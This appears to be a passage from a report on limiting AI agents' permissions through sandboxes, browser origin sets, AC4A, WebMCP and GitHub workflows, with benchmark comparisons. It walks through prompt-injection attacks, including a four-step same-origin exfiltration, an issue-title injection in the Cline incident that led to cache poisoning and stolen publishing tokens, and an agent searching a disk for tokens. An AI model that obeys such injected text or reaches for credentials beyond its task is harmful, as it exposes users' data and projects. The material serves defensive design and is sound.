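The first program lists sizes, the second sorts them and the third keeps the last ten lines. A typed server would need a tool for this question or would have to send the model the whole list. Models can also use these programs well because public text contains many manuals, scripts and forum answers about them.

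The argument against giving an agent a shell is the shell's ambient authority, meaning that commands the agent runs get all the permissions of the user's account. Running a project's tests requires access to one folder and perhaps a test database, but the account may also hold keys to production systems, years of private documents and a login for the company's cloud. Any program the user installs for their own use also becomes available to the agent, without anyone deciding that it should.

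One approach is to leave the shell as it is and run the agent on a disposable machine, a container or virtual machine that exists for one session and holds only the project. The agent can run any command there, but Ana's documents and keys are stored elsewhere. Willison, in *How we contain Claude across products*, quotes Anthropic's reasoning that "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated", whatever the cause of the attempt.

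Each session of Claude Code's web version runs in its own cloud sandbox, and the user's real GitHub token stays outside. According to Anthropic, Git, the version control program, uses a separate credential inside the sandbox to connect to a proxy. The proxy attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub only after checking the repository and confirming that any push goes to the branch chosen for the session.

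This permission covers one branch, which is much narrower than a rule about a command's text or a list of allowed hosts. The proxy can enforce it because Git requests have a known structure that includes the repository and the branch. A session that also uses Railway or a company database would need another proxy that can parse those requests, or a token whose permissions are already narrow.

Short-lived credentials are only a partial safeguard. A forgotten token would eventually stop working, but the deletion at PocketOS took only seconds, so an agent that found the token before it expired could have done the same damage.

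A disposable machine also protects only what is on it. If an agent damages its copy of a project, the user can discard the copy and start again. But an agent whose task is to change a production database can damage data hosted elsewhere. The harm then depends on the token's permissions and on whether the service hosting the data can undo the change.

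## The browser: permissions by site and by page element

A browser agent uses websites through the same pages that people see, so it can work on sites that offer no API, and it doesn't need a token. If Ana has signed in to her email, her bank and her employer's systems, an agent in the same browser can use all of them.

### How a browser agent acts

1. The harness captures the page, either as a screenshot or as the page's structure, a tree of elements such as headings, text fields and buttons.
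2. The model chooses an action, such as clicking at a position, typing text or opening an address.
3. The harness passes the action to the browser, which treats it like input from a mouse and keyboard.
4. The page's own code responds, often by sending a request to the site.
5. The browser attaches the user's session cookie, a secret string that the site issued at sign-in, and the site carries out the request.

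Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, uses screenshots. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that anything visible in the agent's tabs becomes part of the conversation.

Suppose Ana asks an agent to save a draft reply on a webmail site. The model's action may be no more than this:

```
click(812, 644)
```

An agent that clicks where a screenshot showed the "Save" button will send the message instead of saving the draft if a banner has since loaded and pushed "Send" into that position.

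The request that reaches the site specifies an operation and a message, because the site's own code wrote it. But it carries Ana's cookie whether she or the agent clicked, so the site can't distinguish between them. The harness can detect the agent's click but has to infer from the page what the click will do. Neither enforcement point has all the information needed to apply a rule such as "the agent may save drafts but not send them".

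A session usually carries all of the user's permissions on a site. Gmail's OAuth scopes include a read-only one, but Ana can't sign in to the Gmail website in read-only mode. She can keep the agent out of some accounts, and Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. On a service with user roles, she could also give the agent its own account with a limited role, much like the workaround for Railway's tokens.

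Hiding the password from the agent helps less, because once logged in, the agent can still do anything the session allows. For example, Anthropic offers a connection to the password manager 1Password, which fills in the login so that the password never reaches the model.

### Approval site by site

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In manual mode, the extension's newer side panel prompts the user before each action, and the user can allow it once, allow all actions on that website, or deny it. In automatic mode, the default in that panel, a safety check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The third mode runs without the prompts or the safety check.

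The smallest lasting permission Ana can grant therefore covers a whole site. She can approve actions one at a time, but she can't set a rule that lets the extension read her webmail and never send messages. Company administrators can restrict the agent to a list of sites, but that rule also applies to whole sites. Some products offer less control. Michael and Roesner found, for example, that ChatGPT's agent mode didn't let users set any policy for its remote browser.

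Anthropic also restricts particular operations. Even on a site that Ana always allows, the agent has to ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization. The guide prohibits purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions in every mode. A site permission can't make these distinctions, but making them requires something to recognise that a particular button makes a purchase. The guide doesn't explain what enforces the prohibitions. It also prohibits the agent from following instructions found in emails or web pages, known as prompt injection. No software can reliably prevent that, so at least part of the list describes how the agent should behave rather than what it is technically able to do.

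The two help pages also disagree. One lets the agent enter sensitive information with the user's approval, while the other prohibits it.

### Keeping sites apart

Browsers already separate sites with the same-origin policy. An origin is a protocol, hostname and port, such as `https://bank.com`. Code on a page from one origin can't read a page from another, even when the first page displays the second inside a frame.

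An agent that reads the whole screen can undo this separation. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, describe an attack in four steps:

1. The user visits the attacker's page, which loads a sensitive page from another site in a frame.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise what is on the screen.
3. Instructions on the attacker's page tell the agent to include the framed content and type the summary into a form.
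4. The form submits itself, and the attacker receives the text.

The attack works only if the sensitive site allows framing and has a permissive cookie policy. It can also work in reverse, with a malicious advertisement stealing from the page around it.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. They completed the attack on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the conditions for the attack, so a successful injection could have had the same result there. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents only limited information about a page, which was safer but made the agents less useful.

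Google had announced a design meant to prevent this kind of leak in December 2025. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that each task gets a set of read-only origins, where the agent can read content, and a set of read-writable origins, where it can also click and type. A separate gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task, without seeing any untrusted web content.

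Suppose Ana wants an agent to add the ingredients from a recipe site to her shopping basket. The recipe site would be read-only and the shop read-writable. Chrome would not show the model an advertisement framed inside the recipe page, because the advertiser's origin is in neither set. If the recipe contained an instruction to open Ana's email, the gating function would have to approve the mail site first, and it should refuse because email is unrelated to groceries.

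The design also guards against leaks through web addresses. An address such as `attacker.com/?salary=90000` sends the salary figure to the attacker as soon as the browser opens it, so Chrome allows the model to write only known, public addresses.

Google's simpler first version tracked only the read-writable set. That may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner still found the conditions for their attack in Chrome less than two months later.

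Even the full design grants access by whole origin. Google Cloud describes it as limiting an agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but a relevant origin can also hold data the task doesn't need. All GitHub repositories share `github.com`, so an agent with the read and write access it needs to answer a public issue there can also reach Ana's private repositories. In the Invariant Labs demonstration, Google's sets would not have separated the public issue from the private repositories, whereas a token for one repository would have.

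Chrome has other checks for such cases. A second model, which sees only a description of each proposed action, can veto actions that don't serve the user's goal. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site on a fixed list, and before it signs in with a saved password. For purchases and messages, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause", because software has to recognise these actions from the page.

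### How often do injections succeed?

Anthropic publishes most of the detailed figures on prompt injection, and the attack success rates have fallen quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That result is for the model running inside Anthropic's own software, which adds further checks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark, which isn't limited to browsers.

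| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's internal test of Claude in Chrome | Under 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 20.0% within 15 |

Earlier attack success rates were far higher. When Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 on its own and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards. VentureBeat reports February 2026 results for Opus 4.6. In a test with a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. The same model resisted every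 attack in a constrained coding environment.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 says that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. The small Haiku 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) notes that most of Haiku's remaining weakness was in graphical computer use.

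Zero successes in 129 scenarios is encouraging, but attacks could still succeed. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At the 0.08% rate, a million attacks would produce up to 800 successes. That rate comes from known attack techniques, and Anthropic warns that new ones may appear. Attackers can also try more than once, so the rate within 15 attempts matters for anyone whose agent reads many pages.

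Permissions determine how much harm a successful prompt injection can do. An agent that falls for one attack in a thousand is a small risk on a recipe site but a serious risk on a banking site.

### AC4A: permissions for parts of a site

AC4A, a framework published in March 2026 by Sharma and Grossman of the University of Washington, can give an agent access to only part of an application, such as one month of a calendar. The same permissions apply whether the agent calls APIs or uses a browser.

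Each application describes its resources as a tree. A calendar's tree might run from years to months to days:

```
Year(2026)                              all events in 2026
Year(2026)::Month(June)                 all events in June 2026
Year(2026)::Month(June)::Day(29)        all events on 29 June 2026
Year(?)::Month(January)                 every January, in any year
```

Permission for a parent covers everything below it, so permission for 2026 covers June 2026. The question mark stands for every possible value. An application can have more than one tree for the same data. For example, one tree could group credit card transactions by month, and another could contain the five most recent.

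Actions such as "read" and "write" have no hierarchy, so permission to write on a day doesn't include permission to read it.

**The subtraction.** AC4A subtracts the permissions granted from those needed, one action at a time:

```
for each action needed:
    remaining = the resources needed
    for each permission granted for that action:
        subtract its resources from remaining
    if anything remains: refuse
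allow
```

Suppose the agent needs to read January and February 2026, but Ana has granted read access only to January. AC4A subtracts the granted permission from the needed ones, which leaves February, so it blocks the attempt. Its dashboard shows Ana the missing permission, and if she grants it, the next attempt succeeds.

AC4A has no built-in definition of a month and would accept a permission for "Marchuary", so each application has to supply the function that subtracts one resource from another. To keep the check safe, this function has to return at least every part of the original need that the user hasn't granted. Returning too much is safe, though it can block legitimate requests. Sharma and Grossman write that the check stays safe as long as the function never returns anything outside the original need, but a function that always returned an empty result would meet that condition,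 and AC4A would then allow everything.

The application also supplies a permission function, which takes an API call's name and arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a request for events from 1 January to 15 February 2026. The function could return permission to read exactly those 46 days, or it could round up to whole months, which would cover all 59 days of January and February.

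| What the function reports | Days Ana has to grant | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Each day | 46 | No excess |
| January and February | 59 | The agent can also read 16–28 February |
| January only, by mistake | 31 | The call reads 15 days that Ana never granted |

In the second row, Ana has to grant access to the 13 extra days. If she grants only the 46 days that the call reads, AC4A refuses the call because the function reports that it needs 59. The rounding therefore determines how finely she can grant access, even though the tree has a level for days.

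The mistake in the third row is more dangerous, and AC4A can't detect it because it relies on each application's function being correct. Sharma and Grossman's own sample function for a calendar shows how easily such mistakes happen. The function picks the action by searching the call's name for words such as "create", "add", "update" and "edit", and treats every other call as a read. If the calendar had a call named `delete_event`, an agent with only read permission could use it.

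**From a page element to a permission.** A web page can contain thousands of elements, so AC4A uses a configuration file for the ones that matter. The file identifies elements with selectors, the patterns that web designers use to choose which parts of a page to style. Sharma and Grossman wrote one for Outlook's calendar without any help from Microsoft. In simplified form:

| Selector | Action | Resource |
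|---|---|---|
| `div.ZlutZ` (the calendar grid) | Read | The month on display |
| `span:contains('New event')` | Create | Every year |
| `span:contains('Save')` | Write | The date in the form |

AC4A reads the month and the date from the page, since the same grid can show June or July. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A puts a dark box and a cross over every element the agent lacks permission for. It checks again whenever the page or the permissions change.

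The same task can need wider permissions in the browser than through the API. To add an event on 29 June through the API, an agent needs permission to create events on that day. According to the Outlook file, a browser agent needs permission to create events in every year, so that it can press "New event", and permission to write on 29 June, so that it can press "Save". Write permission also covers changing and deleting that day's other events. AC4A applies one set of permissions to both kinds of agent, so the broad permission to create events would apply to API calls too.

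### What happens to an element nobody mapped

Page elements that match no selector stay visible and need no permission. Sharma and Grossman defend this as practical, because most elements are headings, logos and menus. For API calls, they instead suggest that a careful permission function can require very broad permissions for any call it doesn't recognise, which blocks the call for most agents. But each application chooses its own default, and the sample calendar function treats unrecognised calls as reads.

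The browser default matters most when a site changes. `ZlutZ` looks like a name that Microsoft's software generated, and Sharma and Grossman warn that sites randomise such names. If Microsoft renamed it, the selector would match nothing and the agent would see the whole calendar, with no error. A change of language could have a similar effect, because the button in a German version of Outlook is labelled "Speichern" and the rule for "Save" wouldn't cover it.

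Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this failure. If AC4A hid everything that nobody had mapped, a broken selector would hide the calendar and Ana would complain. But the agent would also lose every menu and heading until somebody mapped them. AC4A lets site developers label elements in their own pages, which could make the mapping more reliable but would add to their work.

### Two case studies

The evidence for AC4A consists of two case studies. In the first, an agent played tic-tac-toe and needed permission to see or delete the history of earlier games. The second involved Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet:

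- With no permissions, the agent couldn't read the calendar for June 2026. After the user granted read access to June, it could read June but not July, and it couldn't add an event.
- With read access to flights, the agent could search Expedia but not book. It needed a separate permission to book flight DL 1847.
- After the booking, it still couldn't read the credit card until the user allowed that as well.

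A browser agent met the same limits. On Expedia, a pop-up for rental cars stayed covered because the permission applied only to flights.

These cases show that the mechanism can work on real sites. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests by hand. They did not measure how often AC4A would stop an attack, how many legitimate tasks it would interrupt or how long the configuration files would keep working. They call maintaining these files the framework's most significant practical limitation.

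Some useful permissions are also hard to express. AC4A can't directly allow only purchases under $200, because it can't yet compare values. Permissions last until the user removes them, so an agent given write access to move one meeting could later delete another meeting scheduled for the same day.

AC4A has four modes for choosing permissions. It can ask the user, look for a way around the restriction, or have a language model propose permissions for the user to approve. In the fourth mode, called YOLO, the model grants whatever permissions the agent turns out to need. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond a log.

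### WebMCP: tools that a page declares

Configuration files try to recover the meaning of a button from outside. WebMCP, a proposal by engineers at Google and Microsoft, would have the site supply it. A page's code registers tools with the browser, much as an MCP server lists its tools. A calendar page might declare:

```
name:         create_event
description:  Add an event to the signed-in user's calendar
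arguments:    date, title, guests
```

The page also supplies the function that implements each tool. When an agent calls `create_event`, that function runs in the page with the user's existing session. The agent doesn't have to find the right button, and a later redesign of the page won't necessarily break the tool.

The browser now receives an operation and its arguments instead of a position on the screen. It could allow `create_event` and refuse `delete_event`, or ask Ana before adding guests. However, WebMCP doesn't narrow the session, so an agent that can still click can use the ordinary delete button. As with MCP annotations, the site writes the descriptions, so a malicious page could misdescribe a tool or use its description to inject an instruction.

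In early 2026, WebMCP was a draft in a World Wide Web Consortium community group, not a web standard, and Google had begun offering it to developers as a preview in Chrome. Each site has to add its own tools, so agents will still need to click through sites that don't.

### Does the user's consent bind the site?

A site may not want agents at all. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet browser, whose agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon objected that the agent accessed its store without permission and without identifying itself. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer has the same right to use the store as the customer.

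In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco found in a preliminary ruling that Amazon was likely to show that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of password-protected accounts. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. Neither ruling was a final judgment on whether a customer's consent is enough.

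By the judge's reasoning, Ana's approval in a browser extension gives the agent only her permission, not the site's. Anthropic likewise makes its users responsible for following each site's terms, including any limits on automated access. A site can enforce those limits technically only if it can tell an agent's clicks from its user's, and the session cookie is the same for both.

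## Webhooks: agents started by outside events

In the cases so far, a person gave the agent its task. With a webhook, an outside event can start the agent instead. The receiver registers a web address with a service and chooses some events, and the service sends an HTTP request to that address whenever one of them happens. The request can start an agent when nobody is there to answer a permission prompt, so whoever sets up the agent has to decide its permissions in advance.

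### What a signature proves

Here is a shortened version of the message that GitHub sends when somebody opens an issue in Ana's repository:

```
POST /hooks/github
X-GitHub-Event: issues
X-Hub-Signature-256: sha256=9f3c...

{ "action": "opened",
  "issue": { "number": 512, "title": "PDF export crashes" },
  "sender": { "login": "stranger42" } }
```

The third line is a signature. GitHub and Ana's server share a secret, and GitHub makes the signature by running the secret and the message body through a hash function. Ana's server repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. Somebody who doesn't know the secret can't forge a message or alter a real one.

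The signature proves that GitHub sent the message, but the issue's title comes from whoever opened the issue. If a stranger puts a prompt injection in the title, GitHub still signs the message containing it.

The token and tools available to the agent's job determine what it can do next, regardless of the signature or the text. Ana could verify every signature and still give the job a token that lets it rewrite her repository.

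GitHub signs messages only if Ana has set a secret, and a server that doesn't check the signatures will start a job for anyone who discovers its address. Even a server that does check them will accept a copy of an earlier message unless it records which deliveries it has handled.

### From a stranger's issue to the agent's actions

With GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, Ana doesn't need her own server. She adds a workflow, a file that specifies an event and the jobs to run when it occurs. GitHub runs each job on a temporary machine (a runner) and gives the job a temporary token whose permissions Ana can set in the file. She has no signature to check, because GitHub both detects the event and starts the job. The stranger's text and the job's permissions still matter as much as before.

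Suppose Ana's workflow asks an agent to reply to new issues. She can limit it at several points:

| Step | How Ana can limit it |
|---|---|
| A stranger opens an issue | Let only trusted users start the workflow |
| The workflow puts the issue's text in the agent's prompt | Withhold text written by outsiders |
| The agent chooses a tool | Offer tools for reading and commenting, but no shell |
| The tool calls GitHub with the job's token | Allow writing to issues but not to files |
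| The job uses secrets, the network or files shared with other jobs | Remove the secrets, restrict the network and keep the files separate |
| GitHub publishes the result | Have a person or another program check it first |

An agent that answers bug reports from the public could still do its job under all of these limits except the first two.

In June 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced rules that let administrators control who can start workflows and which events can do so. The strictest default applies to `pull_request_target`, a pull request event whose workflows run in the context of the main repository and can access its secrets. Running a stranger's code in one of these workflows can expose those secrets. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that public repositories would block the event unless their policy explicitly allowed it. The block doesn't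 affect an agent that answers issues, because opening an issue is a different event.

### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers can install as an editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account of what followed, and *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan) gives the account of Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered the weakness.

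Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue. The agent's token could read the repository and write to issues but not push code. However, the agent also had a shell and tools for editing files and fetching web pages. When Khan tested this in a copy of the repository, an instruction in an issue's title got Claude Opus 4.5 to run his code in every attempt.

An attacker could get from there to Cline's releases in three steps:

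1. Code running in the issue workflow replaces files in the cache, where workflows store downloaded packages so that later runs start faster.
2. The workflow that publishes Cline's nightly test version restores the altered files from the same cache and runs the attacker's code.
3. That code copies the publishing tokens, which the nightly workflow needs for its own job.

None of these steps required permission to write to issues or push code, so narrowing the issue agent's GitHub token further would not have helped. The excess authority came from combining a shell with write access to the shared cache. GitHub gave that write access to every workflow, including those that didn't use caching.

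The workflow didn't have permission to delete cache entries, and nobody could overwrite existing ones. But it could add junk until the cache exceeded its size limit, and GitHub would then discard older entries. According to Khan, this had become much easier a month before Cline added the workflow, when GitHub began discarding entries immediately instead of once a day.

The publishing tokens were also too broad. The two stores that distribute Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, so the nightly token could publish the main version too. npm, the registry for the command-line program, can restrict a token to one package, but this didn't help because Cline published both versions under the same package name. If the nightly version had been a separate package, a token restricted to it could not have published the main version.

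Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026 and got no reply, despite several more attempts. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed token didn't appear on the page that staff used to check their work, so the page showed no active tokens.

On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The only addition was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, without users asking for it. Cline released a clean version and revoked the token about eight hours later. Rizwan reports that the company found no other unauthorised releases and no changes to its source code. A researcher at the security company Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), considered the overall impact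 low.

The impact was low because of the payload the attacker chose; the same token could have published malicious code. The stolen tokens for the editor extension would have been even more dangerous if Cline had not replaced them on 9 February, because Cline had recently reached five million installs and editors can update extensions automatically.

Neither account proves that the attacker got in through the issue agent. Khan found signs of cache tampering in nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February, and calls the issue workflow the most obvious path. Rizwan describes the same path but doesn't identify an issue that carried the attack.

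Cline has since stopped using the cache in workflows that hold publishing credentials, and it no longer keeps a long-lived npm token. Any future agent of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. GitHub also changed the cache for all users. *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that workflows outsiders can trigger can no longer write to the main branch's cache when they run in that branch's context. This appears to cover workflows triggered by newly opened issues, although the announcement doesn't mention them. The restricted workflows can still read the cache, so caching still saves them most of the time it did before.

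### Agentic Workflows: one job proposes, another writes

GitHub Agentic Workflows is an open-source tool for running agents in GitHub Actions. It entered public preview on 11 June 2026. GitHub made it generally available on its Free, Team and Enterprise plans on 28 October (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

A maintainer writes a file with a few settings at the top and instructions in ordinary English below, and the tool turns it into a standard workflow. By default, the agent has read-only permissions and runs in a container behind a firewall. To change anything, it submits a request, which GitHub calls a safe output, in a declared format. A separate job with write permission checks the request and carries it out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* defines the agent as running "in an untrusted context", so the write job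 isn't supposed to rely on the agent's good behaviour.

Ana's file for an agent that may add one comment to a new issue, and change nothing else, could look like this:

```
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
    max: 1

Read the new issue. If the report lacks a version number
or steps to reproduce the bug, ask for them.
```

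When the stranger opens issue 512, this happens:

1. GitHub starts the agent's job with a token that can read files and issues.
2. The agent reads the issue and submits a request such as `{ "type": "add_comment", "body": "Which version are you using?" }`.
3. A threat detection job scans the request.
4. The write job checks the request against Ana's settings and posts the comment on issue 512.

If the issue contains a prompt injection, the agent may request something else. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* documents limits that would apply:

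| What the hijacked agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Post a second comment | Exceeds the maximum of one |
| Comment on issue 300 | Not allowed, because comments default to the issue that started the workflow |
| Close issue 512 | Not available, because Ana didn't declare this output |
| Push code to the repository | Not available, for the same reason |
| Post a harmful comment on issue 512 | Possible if it passes the scan and other checks |

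This permission is narrower than any the job's GitHub token can grant. Write access to issues lets a program comment on, edit or close any issue in the repository, any number of times. The write job still needs that access, but the agent controls only a request, which fixed code checks. According to GitHub, the separation adds one job to each run.

The design also avoids the mistake in Hardy's story, where the compiler used its own authority to open a file that a user had named. An agent can ask to attach a file to a new issue by giving its path. Software without write permission reads the file first, and the write job receives only the contents, so it never opens a path that the agent supplied.

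If Ana leaves out the `safe-outputs` section, the agent can still create one issue. She has to turn this off explicitly if she wants an agent that publishes nothing.

### What a permitted comment can still do

The write job limits where and how often the agent can comment, but it can't ensure that the comment is harmless. A hijacked agent could post a link to malware or tell users to fix a bug by running a dangerous command. Readers may trust the comment because it appears to come from the project. By default, a comment can contain up to 50 links. Ana can lower the limit, but according to the documentation it must be a positive number, so she can't use it to ban links.

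A comment can also leak anything the agent has read. This matters little if the agent can read only a public repository. If Ana also gives it access to her private repositories, she recreates the conditions of the Invariant Labs demonstration, except that the data could leak through a comment instead of a pull request.

The threat detection job may catch some of these cases, but it has to judge what the text means, which is harder than counting comments. GitHub's preview announcement (2026) quotes satisfied customers but gives no figures for how many attacks the job catches or how many harmless requests it blocks. Ana can delete a bad comment afterwards, but people who follow the issue may already have received it by email.

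Some outputs have effects beyond the change they describe. In many projects, adding a label can start other workflows, which may have more permissions than the agent. GitHub therefore lets maintainers block labels by pattern. Other outputs can start a workflow directly, and an experimental output can merge a pull request once it passes the configured checks.

Maintainers can also bypass the separation. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover custom jobs or directly granted write permissions. If Ana gave the agent's own job write access to issues, a hijacked agent might be able to close issue 512 without submitting a request.

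The read-only cache blocks the attack path at Cline more directly than separating proposals from writes. That separation alone would not have blocked it, because the attack did not depend on the agent's permission to change anything on GitHub. The container and firewall could also make it harder for injected code to reach other jobs or send out stolen credentials, unless the maintainer has loosened their restrictions too much.

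## The same tasks through different interfaces

Narrow interfaces can limit the damage from a mistaken or hijacked agent, but they may also stop it from finishing its work. Researchers can measure how often this happens by giving agents the same tasks and changing only the interface.

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, did this with 729 office tasks, such as filing an incident or ordering equipment. The tasks ran on three platforms: ServiceNow, which handles IT requests and employs the researchers; GitLab, which hosts software projects; and ERPNext, which manages a company's orders, stock and accounts. The researchers compared three agents:

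- The tool-use agent could call only the named tools of an existing open-source MCP server. The servers offered 83 tools for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab and 7 for ERPNext.
- The web agent operated the platform's pages in a browser.
- The terminal agent had a shell and a file system, and sent requests directly to the platform's API.

A program checked the platform's records before and after each task, or checked the agent's answer if the task was a question. Each cell below gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost of running the model per task.

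| Model | Tool-use | Web | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

With three of the four models, the web and terminal agents completed almost the same share of tasks, but the web agent cost two to six times as much. The tool-use agent completed about half as many. Its low price per attempt is partly misleading, because failed tasks also cost money. With Sonnet, it cost about $1.55 per completed task, compared with $0.77 for the terminal agent, but with Opus the two cost about the same.

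The gap arose mainly because many tasks needed actions that the tools didn't offer. ServiceNow's server had no tool for ordering from the catalogue or reading a dashboard chart, for example, and missing tools like these affected 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. When Bechard and colleagues counted only the 444 tasks of types that all three agents could in principle do, Sonnet's tool-use agent rose to 51.6%, still well below the terminal agent's 72.7%. Even where a tool existed, it often accepted only some of the API's fields, so an agent could create an incident but not fill it in as the task required.

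More tools didn't necessarily help. The tool-use agent came closest to the terminal agent on ERPNext, where it had only seven tools and trailed by 7 to 12 percentage points. Those tools could read, create and update any type of record, but they couldn't delete one. Leaving out this dangerous operation put ten of the 207 ERPNext tasks, or less than 5%, out of reach. On ServiceNow, nearly two thirds of the tasks were out of reach despite a long list of specialised tools.

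These results apply to the servers that the researchers chose and did not improve. A server with more complete tools could do better.

### One tool that can send any request

The terminal agent had two advantages over the tool-use agent. It could send any request to the API, and it could run programs and save files. To separate these, Bechard and colleagues built a fourth agent with a single tool and no shell or file system. A call to raise an incident's priority might look like this:

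```
api_call(method = "PATCH",
         path   = "/api/now/table/incident/4821",
         body   = { "priority": "2" },
         query  = {})
```

The software around the tool added the credential automatically, as it did for the MCP servers.

| Model | Tool-use | Single API tool | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 73.5%, $0.15 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.2%, $0.25 | 78.7%, $1.22 |

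The standard error on the full benchmark is about 1.5 points, so the single-tool agent and the terminal agent effectively tied. Nearly all of the terminal agent's advantage in completing tasks came from being able to send any API request rather than from the shell.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to limit an agent through its tools. The narrow tools kept the agent to a small part of what its credential permitted. Moving to the general tool doubled its success rate but also let it do everything the credential allowed, including any deletions or other harmful operations.

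The experiment varied the tools but not the credential, so it doesn't show that narrow permissions would limit an agent as much as narrow tools. An agent with a general tool and a read-only credential might still answer every question in the benchmark. Bechard and colleagues recommend giving agents accounts limited to a role, and read-only credentials for tasks that only retrieve information. They consider lists of allowed shell commands a weak control, because one permitted `curl` command can reach the whole API. They also suggest keeping the credential in a proxy, although their test software left it in environment variables that the agent could read.

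Giving up the shell did not measurably reduce success on these tasks, and it offers some protection. An agent with no shell can't search the disk for other tokens the way the agent at PocketOS did, and a proxy can check its requests more easily than it can check shell commands.

Harder tasks might change that, since most of the tasks tested needed only a few API calls. A shell can update hundreds of records in one loop and filter large results before the model reads them, while the single-tool agent needs a separate call for each record. Bechard and colleagues therefore treat the single-tool agent as a control and don't propose it as a replacement for the terminal.

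### Graphical and command-line agents on the desktop

A comparison that Zhu and Wang cite seems to favour the opposite interface. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 440 tasks, such as naming audio tracks or drawing a diagram, in 18 desktop applications. Graphical and command-line agents received the same instructions, started from the same state and had to pass the same checks on the final result.

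The graphical agents saw screenshots and could only click, drag, scroll and type. The command-line agents used CLI-Anything, a project that provides ready-made commands for each application. They could use the shell to find these commands and inspect results, but the researchers told them not to edit the application's files directly.

| Model | Graphical agent | Command-line agent |
|---|---|---|
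| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |

Every model tested with both interfaces completed about twice as many tasks or more through the graphical one. However, "command line" here means a fixed set of commands, much like what the tool-use agent had, whereas the terminal agent in the office study could send any request to the API.

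The commands were also incomplete. Zhou and colleagues found that the commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the benchmark's individual checks. They then had Codex, running GPT-5.5, repair the commands until they covered every check. With the repaired commands, the GPT-5.5 agent's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, higher than that of any graphical agent. The 69.3% figure is an upper bound, because the repairs used the benchmark's own checks and might not help with new tasks.

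The two kinds of agent failed for different reasons. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failures from the best agent of each kind:

- For the command-line agent, 93.8% of failures came mainly from commands that were missing or didn't work as documented.
- For the graphical agent, 61.3% came from carrying out a sequence of steps wrongly, such as skipping a confirmation, and 38.7% from not finding the right menu or control.

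One task was to draw a four-page diagram of a software system. The command-line agents created the pages, shapes and connections directly, while the graphical agents ran out of steps partway through. In another task, the graphical agents added four chapter labels to an audiobook, which every command-line agent failed to do.

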